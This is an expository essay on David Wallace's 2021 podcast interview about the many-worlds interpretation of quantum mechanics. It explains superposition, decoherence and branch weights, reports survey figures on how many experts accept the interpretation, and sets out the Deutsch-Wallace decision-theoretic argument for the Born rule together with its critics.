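# David Wallace on many-worlds quantum mechanics: 80,000 Hours Podcast #115

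## The interview and the many-worlds picture it defends

Quantum mechanics is the theory of atoms, molecules and the particles that compose them. Since large things consist of small ones, physicists rely on it for everything from transistors to the distribution of galaxies. They agree on how to calculate with it but not on what the calculations describe. The American physicist Hugh Everett proposed one answer in 1957, known as the Everett or many-worlds interpretation. On this view, the quantum state of the universe never collapses to a single result, so every outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of a universe that keeps dividing.

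David Wallace, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh who also has an earlier doctorate in theoretical physics, defended the many-worlds theory at book length in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012). On 12 November 2021 he discussed it for about three hours on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, run by an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) gives the full transcript. The host, Robert Wiblin, asks what the theory is, why anyone believes it and whether it should change how people live. The last part of the interview covers physics careers and the nature of time.

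### Superposition and the measurement problem

Wallace starts with an electron that can take one of two paths. The paths cross, and the electron then leaves by one of two exits. If only one path is open, half the electrons leave by each exit, whichever path it is. With both paths open, experimenters can tune the apparatus so that every electron leaves by the same exit. This is surprising because the choice of path seems to make no difference, so one would expect another even split. The result is the same when the electrons go through one at a time, so it cannot come from interactions between them.

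Wallace (2023), in the review article *Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, works through the same experiment with photons, the particles of light. The quantum state gives each possibility a number, its amplitude, which may be negative. Under the Born rule, the probability of a measurement outcome is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. A photon on the first path has amplitude 1/√2 for exit A and 1/√2 for exit B. On the second path it has 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B. Squaring any of these gives one half, which is the even split for a single path. With both paths open, each path also has amplitude 1/√2, which multiplies its exit amplitudes, and the contributions from the two paths are added before squaring. The total amplitude is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for exit A and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for exit B.

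A superposition is a state in which a system has two or more alternative properties at once, such as an electron on both paths. Interference occurs when the parts of a superposition reinforce or cancel each other. Ignorance of the true path could not produce interference, because if each photon took one path or the other, and each path gave an even split, the overall split would be even too. Lengthening either path by half a wavelength also sends all the photons to B instead of A, so something physical seems to be happening on both paths in every run. Wallace also argues from chemistry that the "cloud" chemists draw around an atom's nucleus cannot be just a map of where the electron might be, because each energy level of the atom corresponds to a whole cloud and not to any one position in it.

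Superpositions would trouble few people if they were confined to small things, but they spread to large ones. Suppose a measuring device has a pointer that swings left when the electron is on the left and right when it is on the right. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, is linear, meaning that a sum of two states evolves into the sum of what each would become alone. An electron on both paths therefore puts the pointer in a superposition of left and right. If the pointer controls a poison, as in Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat ends up in a superposition of alive and dead. An observer who looks at the cat goes into a superposition of seeing a live cat and a dead one, and so does anyone the observer tells.

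Nobody reports seeing a pointer in two positions at once. Laboratories record one result each time, with the frequencies that the Born rule predicts. In practice, physicists treat a superposition as two things at once when it is small, and as one thing or the other, with probabilities, when it reaches everyday size. The measurement problem is that no equation marks this change, and measuring devices are made of atoms like everything else. Wallace presents the problem as a dilemma about the quantum state. If the state describes how things are, pointers should be in two positions at once, but if it only lists probabilities, interference should not happen.

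### Three responses

One response is to change the philosophy. The best-known version is the Copenhagen interpretation, a family of views descended from Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg that treats observation as a basic concept in physics. It fits naturally with instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools for predicting observations, not descriptions of the world. Wallace thinks the early instrumentalists were right to want to avoid commitments that no evidence could support. The Copenhagen interpretation also suits laboratory work, where someone prepares a system, leaves it alone for a while and then measures it.

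Instrumentalism is hard to apply to the Sun. Astrophysicists model a hundred million years of nuclear fusion as one continuous quantum process, and some of their evidence about the Sun's past output comes from the fossil record. Calling a fossil a measurement of the ancient Sun is a stretch. A physicist could postpone the collapse until a present-day astronomer looks, but Wallace argues that the physicist would by then have done a hundred million years of physics as Everett would, and only added a collapse at the end. He also repeats an older objection to instrumentalism, that nobody can describe observations without using theory, since even a word like "laser" is theoretical.

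Another response is to change the physics. Dynamical collapse theories alter the Schrödinger equation so that large superpositions do not last. Hidden-variable theories add something to the quantum state, such as the definite particle positions of the de Broglie–Bohm theory, which determines whether the cat is alive. Many philosophers like both approaches because they keep a single world and give observers no special role. Wallace objects that they cover only a fragment of what quantum mechanics covers. They work for slow-moving particles, but he says that extending them to quantum field theory, the framework behind particle physics, remains an open problem. Their advocates answer that they should expect slow progress because mainstream physicists outnumber them a thousand to one, and Wallace does not find that unreasonable.

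Everett's response changes neither. He takes the superposition of live and dead cats at face value and denies that it conflicts with what people see. Wallace explains that if the theory were true and someone looked at such a cat, one part of the superposition would contain an observer who sees a live cat, and the other an observer who sees a dead one. Neither would see double or notice anything odd. He illustrates this with a story, almost certainly apocryphal, in which Ludwig Wittgenstein asks why people resisted the idea that the earth goes round the sun. A colleague answers that it looks as if the sun goes round the earth, and Wittgenstein asks what it would have looked like if the earth went round the sun.

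Wallace concedes that there is "no intuitive case for many-worlds theory". He holds it mainly because he sees no viable alternative, given that he wants to keep a very successful physics and wants theories to describe the world without a built-in observer. His argument therefore depends on his reasons for rejecting the alternatives. His rejection of one of them, changing the physics, is partly a bet about research that few people have attempted. Experiments have not settled the matter either. Physicists have put molecules of sixty carbon atoms into superpositions, but Wallace grants that no one can exclude some new process that destroys superpositions at a larger scale.

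Wallace's main doubt about the Everett interpretation, one that critics seldom raise, is that it is "so cosmological". It makes sense as a theory of the whole universe but is hard to make sense of as a theory of particular small systems. Physics has mostly succeeded by treating parts of the universe one at a time, and he worries about extending a theory beyond that.

Lay people tell Wallace that so many worlds seem extravagant. In reply, he describes a theory on which only the solar system exists. It would get nearly every prediction right apart from some faint lights in the sky, yet astronomers believe in a hundred billion galaxies. The comparison is imperfect, since telescopes collect light from other galaxies and no instrument inside one branch detects another. His stronger argument is that scientists use simplicity to cut unnecessary parts from a theory, and the branches follow from equations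 physicists already use, much as an endlessly intricate fractal follows from one short formula. Removing the other branches would require adding a collapse to the theory. This answers the complaint about the number of worlds, but a critic who thinks the equations alone do not amount to worlds needs a different answer.

### How branches form

Wallace says it is "dead easy" to put a person into a superposition. The person need only watch a Geiger counter, because the atom that triggers it is in a superposition of decaying at many different times. The hard part is stopping the superposition from spreading. To show interference, an experimenter must bring the parts back together before the difference between them affects anything else in the world. This is difficult with electrons, because their charge disturbs whatever is near, and easier with photons and neutrons. It is hopeless with a human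 being, because even gravitational radiation would carry the difference away. No law strictly forbids undoing the spread, but nobody will ever do it, just as nobody will ever make a melted ice cube re-form in its glass.

Decoherence is the spread of a superposition into its surroundings, after which its parts no longer noticeably interfere. It explains why a large superposition is indistinguishable in practice from a set of alternatives with probabilities, but it does not remove any of the alternatives. On the Everett interpretation, they all persist. A branch is a part of the universal quantum state that behaves like a separate classical world after decoherence.

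Branching spreads outward through physical interactions, no faster than light, so branching on Earth reaches the Andromeda galaxy about two million years later. If two people on distant planets each measure one particle of a pair, each person at first has two local branches. Four branches containing both people form only after signals have passed between them.

Philosophers have asked what justifies saying that there are two cats rather than one cat in an indefinite condition. Wallace answers with an analogy to tigers. A zoologist could in principle study how a tiger hunts by tracking every molecule in it, but would miss the patterns that matter. Molecules form cells and cells form animals, which behave in stable ways that ecologists can describe without mentioning molecules. That stability justifies talking about tigers, even though tigers don't appear in any fundamental law. Similarly,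 one part of the quantum state has the structure of a live cat and another has the structure of a dead cat, and the two parts no longer affect each other, so by the same standard there are two cats. Someone who accepts only what fundamental physics defines exactly will reject this conclusion, but would have to reject tigers too.

### Counting branches and weighing them

Things that emerge in this way tend to have vague edges. At a finer grain, one branch turns out to be many very similar branches. At a still finer grain, the pieces eventually interfere with each other and can no longer rightly be called worlds, but there is no exact grain at which this happens. Wallace compares asking how many worlds there are to asking how many clouds are in the sky. On a cloudy day, zero and 10 to the power of 30 are both wrong, but a wide range of answers is reasonable. For worlds, he offers a lower bound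 of 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 20 and declines to name a best figure.

Wallace told Wiblin that counting branches "doesn't really work", and that talk of what happens in most of them is "a sort of metaphor" for a collection of branches whose total probability is high. The claim in the episode page's summary that more probable things "happen in far more branches" is therefore misleading.

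The many-worlds picture relies on branch weight, the squared magnitude of a branch's amplitude. The weights of all branches add up to one. Suppose a measurement has amplitude 0.6 for "left" and 0.8 for "right", so the weights are 0.36 and 0.64. If someone describes the "left" branch more finely, as two branches of weight 0.18 each, the number of branches rises from two to three, but the total weight of "left" stays at 0.36. The total weight of an outcome, unlike the number of branches, does not depend on how finely one describes it. Weight does not measure how much energy or matter a branch contains.

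Now add a bet on that measurement, which pays £10 on "left" and costs £5 on "right". The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability or, in a branching universe, by its branch weight. If each pound counts as one unit of utility, the bet has an expected utility of 0.36 × 10 − 0.64 × 5 = 0.4, compared with zero for declining. Someone who believes in a single world takes 0.36 to be the chance of winning. An Everettian thinks the gambler will have successors who win and successors who lose, and takes 0.36 to be the weight of the winning branches. The expected utility is the same either way, which is why Wallace thinks that branching mostly doesn't affect practical and ethical choices. When philosophers object, they most often ask him what justifies treating a weight as a probability when both outcomes are certain to occur.

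### What happens in some branch

An event happens in some branch if quantum theory gives it a probability above zero, so "everything happens" is an overstatement. If a fair die is thrown a million times and each throw depends on quantum chance, there is a branch in which it lands on six every time. The weight of that branch is (1/6)^1,000,000, which as a decimal has about 778,000 zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit. There is no branch in which a person flies like Superman, because physical law forbids it. Whether the electron's charge varies between branches is unknown. It may vary if some deeper theory allows different values, but not if the fundamental laws fix it.

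Wallace thinks there is probably no branch in which he decided to shoot someone that morning. Quantum chance affects everyday life when physicists run quantum experiments, when natural processes magnify single events (as when a cosmic ray causes a mutation that leads to cancer), and when chaotic systems such as the weather amplify tiny differences. A healthy brain does not seem to randomise in this way when it acts on reasons. An extremely unlikely run of misfiring neurons might make his finger pull a trigger, but he would call that a muscular spasm, not a decision. But a whim, such as which shirt to wear, may well vary between branches.

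Wallace calls this partly a guess about how psychology and the philosophy of mind will turn out, and the answer depends on what counts as deciding. A movement that looks exactly like the act probably occurs in some branch, at a negligible weight. Evolution depends more on chance than character does. He finds it extremely plausible that in some branches the dinosaurs survived and descendants of velociraptors became intelligent, and fairly plausible that in some branches horses did. A podcasting horse named Robert Wiblin might even exist in a very distant branch, though it would only resemble the host.

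### How many experts agree

In 2021, Wallace called many-worlds "a respected minority position" among philosophers of physics, with much less support than collapse and hidden-variable theories combined. He saw almost no interest among physicists in changing the physics, and thought many-worlds and the Copenhagen interpretation had roughly equal support among them. But he thought their most popular choice was not to think about the question at all.

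Newer figures support only some of this. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reports a survey by the journal *Nature* with 1,101 respondents, mainly physicists. Copenhagen drew 36%, approaches that treat the quantum state as information 17%, many worlds 15%, the de Broglie–Bohm theory 7% and spontaneous collapse 4%. Copenhagen therefore had more than twice the support of many worlds, and the last two, which change the physics, had 11% between them, a small share but more than almost nothing. The survey gives more support to Wallace's remark about indifference, since only 24% thought their favoured interpretation was correct and the rest considered it merely adequate or useful. Respondents also disagreed about how to describe the electron with two routes. When asked whether an unobserved electron passes through both of two slits, 31% agreed, 14% disagreed and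 48% called the question meaningless.

The 15% may not accurately measure support for many worlds. *Nature* had grouped it with "consistent histories", an interpretation without branching worlds, and later published a correction. The journal had also emailed more than 15,000 researchers, and those who replied may be unusually interested in the subject. An earlier poll by Maximilian Schlosshauer, Johannes Kofler and Anton Zeilinger found similar support for many worlds, at 18%, according to Science News' *Poll of quantum physicists shows agreement, disagreement and something in between*.

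In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Roughly 560 gave a view on quantum mechanics. Among them, 17% chose many worlds alone, 19% hidden variables alone and 15% collapse alone. Hidden variables and collapse, the two options that change the physics, together had about twice the support of many worlds. That fits Wallace's ranking, although he was speaking of philosophers of physics and the survey covered philosophers of every specialism. Among physicists, there is little sign that a younger generation is settling the matter. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks the *Nature* results down by career stage and shows a spread of views at every stage.

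## How branch weights come to guide choice

### Two problems about probability

Physicists test quantum mechanics by comparing predicted probabilities, such as 0.627, with the results of repeated experiments. Wallace says that people have generally seen only two ways for probability to enter physics. One is ignorance of the starting conditions, as when nobody knows enough about the air to predict which way a floating particle will drift. The other is real randomness in the laws, which is how most people think of radioactive decay. The Everett interpretation has neither, because the Schrödinger equation is deterministic and someone who knows the whole quantum state before a measurement can already predict that every outcome will occur.

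In *Everettian Rationality* (2002), Wallace divides the problem of probability in two. The incoherence problem is how any outcome can be uncertain when all of them occur. The quantitative problem is why the probabilities should be those given by the Born rule rather than any others.

Everettians disagree about the incoherence problem. The philosopher Simon Saunders holds that a person about to branch should expect to become one of the successors and be uncertain which, even if they know the complete quantum state. The physicist Lev Vaidman puts the uncertainty just after the branching, when each observer is in one branch but has not yet looked at the result. The philosopher Hilary Greaves denies that there is anything to be uncertain about. On her view, the person will have several descendants and must decide how much to care about each. In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*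 (2005), Wallace sides with Saunders but argues that the Born rule can be defended on Greaves's view too.

A blunt reply to the quantitative problem is that branch weights already obey the mathematical rules for probabilities, and nobody asks physicists to prove that the quantity they call length really is length. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, Wallace (2018) has "a good deal of sympathy" for this reply but wants a more positive answer.

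Everett tried to use frequencies to justify treating branch weights as probabilities. As an observer repeats a measurement, the total weight of the branches whose results stray far from the Born rule shrinks towards zero. Wallace points out that this argument is circular, because an observer may ignore those branches only if low weight means low probability, which is what the argument was supposed to show. He adds that attempts to define probability by frequency in a single world have the same problem, since a fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row and we could say only that this is very improbable.

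### The argument from symmetry

Wallace's short answer in the interview starts with the symmetry of a die. Because nothing distinguishes one face from another, symmetry is a better reason to give a six probability one sixth than the usual one, that there are six possible results. A die can land in infinitely many ways if one describes them finely enough. In a single world, however, the symmetry explanation fails because one face does end up on top. If the laws are deterministic, the throw itself cannot have been perfectly symmetric. Wallace notes in his paper that a physicist must then assume a probability distribution over the ways of throwing the die to recover the figure of one sixth, and so has not explained probability in terms of anything else.

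A perfectly symmetric quantum die, thrown in a perfectly symmetric way, ends in an equal superposition of all six results, so in a branching universe nothing has to break the symmetry. Wallace told Wiblin and Harris that this gives a reason to treat the six results as equally likely, and that one can handle unequal weights by dividing outcomes into smaller ones of equal weight. For instance, an outcome of weight 2/3 becomes two outcomes of weight 1/3.

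This sketch assumes that a rational person has no other reason to favour one of the six branches, and that dividing a branch does not change its importance. The full argument states such assumptions as axioms about rational choice.

### Deutsch's proposal

The physicist David Deutsch made the first proposal of this kind in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999). He considers a game in which the player knows a system's quantum state and will receive a payoff that depends on the result of a measurement. The value of the game is the guaranteed payoff that the player would consider equally good. Deutsch uses the parts of decision theory that do not mention probability to try to work out what this value must be.

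Suppose a game has two outcomes with equal amplitudes, one paying 10 and the other 4, and is worth V to the player. The banker, who pays these amounts, gets −10 or −4. Deutsch assumes that the banker's side is worth −V, since whatever one side gains the other loses. He also assumes that adding a fixed sum to every payoff adds that sum to the value. If the banker receives an extra 14 in either case, the banker's side is therefore worth 14 − V. The banker then gets 4 where the player gets 10, and 10 where the player gets 4. Because the amplitudes are equal, this swap leaves the quantum state of the game unchanged, so the banker's side must also be worth V. So V = 14 − V, which gives V = 7, the average of 10 and 4.

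Deutsch calls this the "pivotal result", because it puts a value on a game with no single predictable outcome without assuming any probabilities. He extends it to unequal weights by linking the measured system to a second one, whose outcomes divide the original ones into equal parts. This works directly when the weights are fractions. For other weights, he shows that the value lies between the values of slightly better and slightly worse games with fractional weights.

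In *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (1999), Barnum, Caves and colleagues objected that Deutsch's derivation contained hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace replied that the flaw they found disappears under the Everett interpretation, which Deutsch had assumed without making that clear. But Wallace also found Deutsch's assumptions about value too strong, because they imply that a rational person would risk the mortgage money for a one-in-a-million chance of gaining Europe's gross national product. Wallace's later proof does not use those assumptions.

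### What a bet is for someone who will branch

Anyone who bets on a measurement in a branching universe will have some successors who win and others who lose. Wallace imagines a sceptic objecting that the money goes to copies of the gambler, not to the gambler. He answers that everyone who bets is acting for a future self, with or without branching. In his view, a later person is the gambler's future self because of causal and structural connections to the gambler now, and each successor has those connections. He finds it hard to see why having several future selves should make any of them matter less.

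The gambler therefore has to weigh the gains of some successors against the losses of others. One policy is to weigh them by branch weight, which leads to the same bets as using the Born rule's probabilities in a single world. Wallace sets out to prove that every other policy violates some requirement of rationality.

### The axioms

Wallace assumes the agent knows that the Everett interpretation is true and knows the quantum state, or at least the weights of the possible outcomes. An act is a whole sequence of preparing a system, measuring it and paying out. These are all physical processes, so a single transformation of the quantum state can represent the sequence. Two outcomes count as the same reward if the agent does not care about the difference between them, as with two million-dollar cheques of different colours.

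Some axioms concern what the agent can do. The agent can always give any particular reward to every successor, and can always split a branch into parts with any chosen proportions. Wallace bases these axioms on the facts that people can hand over envelopes of cash and that experimenters can prepare quantum systems in any state.

The agent can also erase information. Suppose one person has won £10 after the result "up" and another has won £10 after "down". Each can keep the money but discard the measured system and every record of the result, so that the two end up in exactly the same quantum state. Nobody could aim for one exact state. But Wallace argues that, since agents cannot tell which exact erasure they are performing, all such erasures should count as available if any one does.

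The remaining axioms concern what a rational agent prefers:

- Ordering: the agent can rank any two acts, with ties allowed, and the rankings are transitive. Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Diachronic consistency: the agent's present preferences agree with those that all the agent's future selves will have. If every successor would be indifferent between two follow-up acts, the agent is indifferent between them now.
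- Microstate indifference: the agent does not care about the exact quantum state underlying a given large-scale situation.
- Branching indifference: the agent does not care about branching that changes nobody's reward.
- State supervenience: preferences between acts depend only on the quantum states the acts produce, however anyone describes the acts.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers one act to another, sufficiently small changes to the acts will not alter that preference. A companion axiom makes the slightly changed acts available.

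Wallace defends the less familiar axioms mainly by arguing that branching is constant and uncontrollable, so nobody could act on preferences that violated them.

### Equal weights

The proof begins with two bets on a system in an equal superposition of "plus" and "minus". One pays a reward on plus and the other pays the same reward on minus. If |…⟩ stands for the state of a branch, the bets lead to these states:

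Bet on plus: 1/√2 |plus, reward⟩ + 1/√2 |minus, nothing⟩

Bet on minus: 1/√2 |plus, nothing⟩ + 1/√2 |minus, reward⟩

These are different states, because the records of the measurement differ. By the erasure axiom, the successors can wipe out those records. Whichever bet the agent chose, the state is then:

1/√2 |blank, reward⟩ + 1/√2 |blank, nothing⟩

Erasing the record may cause further branching but changes nobody's reward, so by branching indifference the successors do not care whether the record is erased. By diachronic consistency, the original agent is therefore indifferent between each bet and the same bet followed by erasure. The two bets followed by erasure produce the same state, so by state supervenience the agent is indifferent between those too. By ordering, these indifferences combine, so the agent must be indifferent between betting on plus and betting on minus.

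The argument does not work for unequal amplitudes. If plus has amplitude 0.6 and minus has 0.8, then after erasure the reward has amplitude 0.6 under one bet and 0.8 under the other. The states differ, so the agent may prefer one of the bets.

### Unequal weights

Wallace compares two bets. The first has two branches, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, and gives a reward on the 2/3 branch. The second has three branches of weight 1/3 each and gives the same reward on two of them. Someone who counted branches would prefer the second bet, because it gives the reward on two thirds of its branches rather than half. Wallace argues that a rational agent is indifferent between the two.

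Branching availability lets the successor on the branch of weight 2/3 perform a further measurement that splits the branch into two parts of weight 1/3 without changing the reward. Branching indifference implies that this successor does not mind whether the split happens, and diachronic consistency implies that the original agent does not mind either. After the split there are three branches of weight 1/3, with the reward on two of them, as in the three-branch bet. Erasure removes any remaining differences, and state supervenience and ordering complete the argument as before.

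The method works for any weights, not only simple fractions. Suppose one act gives a reward on branches of weight 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives it on two branches of weight 0.3. Each branch of the first act can be split in half, matching the proportions of the second, which gives weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05. Each branch of the second act can be split five to one, matching the proportions of the first, which gives the same four weights. In general, by Wallace's equivalence lemma, a rational agent is indifferent between two acts that give the same total weight to each reward.

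It follows that a rational agent can ignore an outcome only if its weight is zero. Suppose the agent did not care what happened on a branch of weight 1/1,000. The equivalence lemma implies that the agent would not care about any other branch of that weight either. A thousand such branches can make up the whole outcome of an act, so the agent would not care about anything, which contradicts the assumption that some rewards are better than others.

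The agent must also prefer more weight on a better reward. Say one act gives a prize on branches with a combined weight of 0.5, a second gives the same prize on branches with a combined weight of 0.3, and both give nothing elsewhere. The agent can divide both acts into parts of weight 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 that differ only in the middle part, where the first act gives the prize and the second gives nothing. Successors on that part prefer the prize and all the others are indifferent, so by diachronic consistency the agent prefers the first act.

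### From weights to expected utility

The last step assigns numbers to rewards by a standard method. A good reward R gets U(R) = 1, and a worse reward S gets U(S) = 0. For a reward T in between, U(T) is the weight at which the agent would be indifferent between having T for certain and having R on branches with that total weight and S on the rest. If that weight is 0.6, then U(T) = 0.6. Continuity ensures that the scale ranks rewards correctly, by ruling out rewards infinitely better than others or better by an infinitely small amount.

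Suppose an act gives R on weight 0.2, S on weight 0.3 and T on weight 0.5. By the definition of U(T), the successors who receive T would be indifferent between keeping it and exchanging it for a further bet that gives R on 0.6 of their weight and S on 0.4. Reward availability and branching availability guarantee that they can make this exchange. It moves 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the total weight to R and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to S. By diachronic consistency, the original agent is also indifferent to the exchange.

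| Reward | Utility | Weight before the exchange | Weight after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| S | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| T | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

The act is therefore exactly as good as one that gives R on half the weight and S on the other half, which is worth 0.5. Calculating the expected utility directly gives the same value: 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The agent can replace any act with finitely many rewards between R and S with an equally good bet between R and S alone, then rank the acts by how much weight each gives to R.

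This procedure does not require the agent to value money in proportion to its amount. Wallace remarks that a person can rationally refuse to trade a house for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning Microsoft. Someone who refuses assigns Microsoft less than a thousand times the utility of the house.

### What the theorem establishes

According to the Born rule theorem, any agent who satisfies the axioms has a utility function on rewards, unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The agent prefers one act to another if and only if the first has higher expected utility, calculated with branch weights. A rational agent must therefore act as if an outcome of weight 0.36 had probability 0.36. The theorem does not determine what the agent should value.

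Wallace calls his focus "deliberately narrow" and sets two questions aside. The first is how a rule for betting bears on using probability to judge the evidence for quantum mechanics. This is a serious question for an Everettian, because every possible run of results occurs somewhere, including runs that would mislead the scientists who saw them. The second is how the rule relates to the everyday idea of probability as a guide under uncertainty. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the quantum state, and Wallace says extending it to unknown states takes further mathematics.

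Even so, he thinks the result compares well with ordinary decision theory, which has a similar theorem. An agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must bet according to some set of probabilities, but the axioms do not determine which. Someone who gives a 99% probability to heads on a coin that seems perfectly fair violates none of the axioms. To rule this out, most philosophers add what David Lewis called the Principal Principle: if you know that the objective chance of an event is p, your degree of belief in it should also be p. They postulate this link, whereas Wallace claims to derive the corresponding link between branch weight and rational betting. He concludes that critics who demand a justification from Everettians are asking for something they cannot supply themselves.

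Wallace had earlier been more modest. In *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* (2002), he described an Everettian version of the Principal Principle as "at least as defensible as the usual" one. Brown and Ben Porath (2020), in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, argue that the theorem does not justify the principle. They question whether objective chances exist, and observe that Deutsch and Wallace themselves disagree about what probability means. Deutsch holds that a rational person bets as if random processes occurred but would deny that they do. Wallace thinks that objective probabilities are real and that the proofs show they are branch weights. The theorem supports the Principal Principle only for someone who accepts that chances are branch weights, since otherwise it connects betting with weights and not with chances.

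### Physical chances and personal probabilities

Some probabilities are not branch weights. In Wiblin and Harris's 2021 podcast episode, Wallace put the probability that Donald Trump would seek the Republican nomination for president at about 25%. He explained that this figure described the odds at which he would bet, not the share of branches in which Trump would run. He suspected that Trump would run in virtually all branches or virtually none, but did not know which.

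He contrasted this with the half-life of the neutron, which he regards as a physical chance. Brown and Ben Porath quote an argument from his 2012 book that people can be mistaken about such probabilities and can measure them in a laboratory, which would make little sense if the numbers only expressed someone's judgement. They are less sure that such chances exist. They describe two methods physicists use to measure the neutron's lifetime, which give results that differ by four standard deviations. The most accurate measurement by one method gave 877.7 seconds, with an uncertainty of 0.7. Physicists treat the disagreement as a puzzle, whereas two people who offer different odds on an election may have different information.

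Wallace thinks we need both kinds of probability. The Born rule theorem covers only physical chances, and Deutsch likewise held that using probabilities from any other source in decisions needs a separate justification. So an Everettian who gives a political outcome a 25% probability and multiplies a payoff by it relies on ordinary decision theory, just as someone who believes in a single world does.

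## Whether the argument for the Born rule succeeds

Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, accepts that the proof is mostly correct as mathematics, apart from some errors that seem fixable. He and other critics dispute whether a rational person has to accept the axioms. They also question whether a rule for betting can do everything science needs probability to do.

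### Counting branches

The obvious rival to the Born rule is branch counting, which gives every branch equal probability. In a measurement with weight 0.36 for "left" and 0.64 for "right", both results will occur, and none of the observer's successors can detect the weights. It is therefore unclear why the successor who sees "right" should count for more.

Wallace's quickest reply, in Wiblin and Harris, is that giving every branch equal probability leads to a contradiction. Suppose a coin toss has two branches, heads and tails, and the person tosses again only after heads. There are now three branches: heads then heads, heads then tails, and tails. If each has probability 1/3, the first toss had a 2/3 chance of landing heads. But before the second toss there were only two branches, so the chance was 1/2.

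The same fault appears in bets. Wallace considers a prize of utility r for one result of a two-way measurement, which someone who counts branches values at r/2. If the winner then makes another two-way measurement, which doesn't affect the prize, two of the three branches are winning ones and the value rises to 2r/3. If every winner made ten such measurements in a row, there would be 1,024 winning branches and one losing branch, and the value of the bet would be almost r.

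*The Everett Interpretation* (2021) describes a different rule that avoids the contradiction by dividing probability equally at each branching. Heads keeps its 1/2, and the two branches that follow get 1/4 each. These figures are consistent, but they depend on how one describes the branching. Three results get 1/3 each if they appear in a single split, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if they appear in two quick splits. Wallace holds that physics favours neither description, because branching is continuous. The coin example therefore refutes only the simplest kind of counting, and the case against other kinds depends on there being no definite number of branches.

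One worry about that answer is that it is odd to believe in a vast number of worlds and deny that they have a number. Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, proposes a way to count them. His method divides every outcome into branches of the same small amplitude and compares how many each outcome has. The amplitudes of separate branches combine like the perpendicular sides in Pythagoras's theorem, so their squares add up. An outcome of amplitude 0.6 therefore divides into 36 branches of amplitude 0.1, because 36 × 0.1² = 0.6², and an outcome of amplitude 0.8 divides into 64. With branches of amplitude 0.01, the numbers are 3,600 and 6,400. Changing the branch amplitude changes the totals but not their ratio, which agrees with the Born rule.

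Saunders also requires that probabilities change smoothly with the quantum state. Under ordinary branch counting, the probability of an outcome can jump from zero to one half as soon as its amplitude rises above zero. His rule has no such jumps. He points out that Ludwig Boltzmann counted the states of a gas in much the same way, and that Planck and Einstein used the method in early quantum theory.

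Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, calls Saunders's new count a step in the right direction but objects that the rule does not follow from the basic postulates of quantum mechanics. The objection is fair, because Saunders needs a reason to give equal count to branches of equal amplitude rather than to branches alike in some other respect. Wallace's argument about two bets with equal weights provides one, so the new count works better as a supplement to his proof than as a replacement for it.

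### Caring about one's successors

Wallace's proof excludes ordinary branch counting by combining diachronic consistency with branching indifference, and much of the criticism concerns these two axioms. Wallace defends both as conditions for acting at all. Plans take time to carry out, and nobody can plan if their later selves keep wanting something else. He grants that small conflicts are normal, as when someone asks a friend not to let them order a third glass of wine. Someone might even make a single copy of themselves and send it to do an unpleasant job, which would be callous but not irrational. But Everettian branching happens trillions of times a second, and a person who conflicted with their successors after every branching could not carry out any plan. He defends branching indifference similarly, arguing that nobody could act on a preference about branching because nobody can control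 it or say how much of it has happened.

The philosopher David Albert offered a deliberately silly counterexample, in which the agent multiplies each branch's weight by their own body mass there, because there is more of the agent in branches where they are heavier. Wallace answers that such an agent would want the successors who win a bet to gain weight and those who lose to diet. The successors would not care about this, so the agent would have to hire minders to make them do it, and this conflict breaks diachronic consistency.

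The reply works because body mass can change after the bet, whereas the weights of a branch's parts always add up to the branch's original weight, however it later divides. As Saunders recounts, Everett showed that the squared amplitude is the only measure with this property among those that depend only on a branch's quantum amplitude. So anyone who agrees to care about their successors according to such a measure has nearly accepted the Born rule. It remains open whether a rational person must care about them in that way.

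The philosopher Huw Price suggested that a person might treat their successors as a just ruler treats subjects, and refuse to let one suffer for the benefit of the rest. Wallace replies that the agent can express most of this concern by assigning very low utility to suffering. But someone who would refuse a better reward whenever it came with a terrible punishment, however small the punishment's weight, violates the continuity axiom. Wallace concedes that he needs continuity mainly to exclude infinite utilities, and that a more complicated version of the theorem could allow them.

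Assigning a lower utility to suffering does not capture a concern for how rewards are spread across successors. Mandolesi argues that diachronic consistency implicitly rules out such a concern. He describes three bets on an electron with equal weights for "up" and "down". Bet A pays $1,000 on up and costs $100 on down. Bet B pays $1,000 on up and nothing on down. In bet C, the agent plays B, and the successors who win nothing then play A.

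| Bet | Weight on winning $1,000 | Weight on $0 | Weight on losing $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

If the agent would rather play A than not bet, diachronic consistency requires them to prefer C to B. This is clearly right if the bets are judged by weight, because the branches where the agent wins $1,000 have a total weight of 3/4 under C and 1/2 under B. But Wallace is trying to prove that weight matters. Someone who does not yet believe this sees that both bets have successors who win $1,000, but only C has successors who lose money. Mandolesi concludes that the axiom presupposes some measure of how much each set of branches matters.

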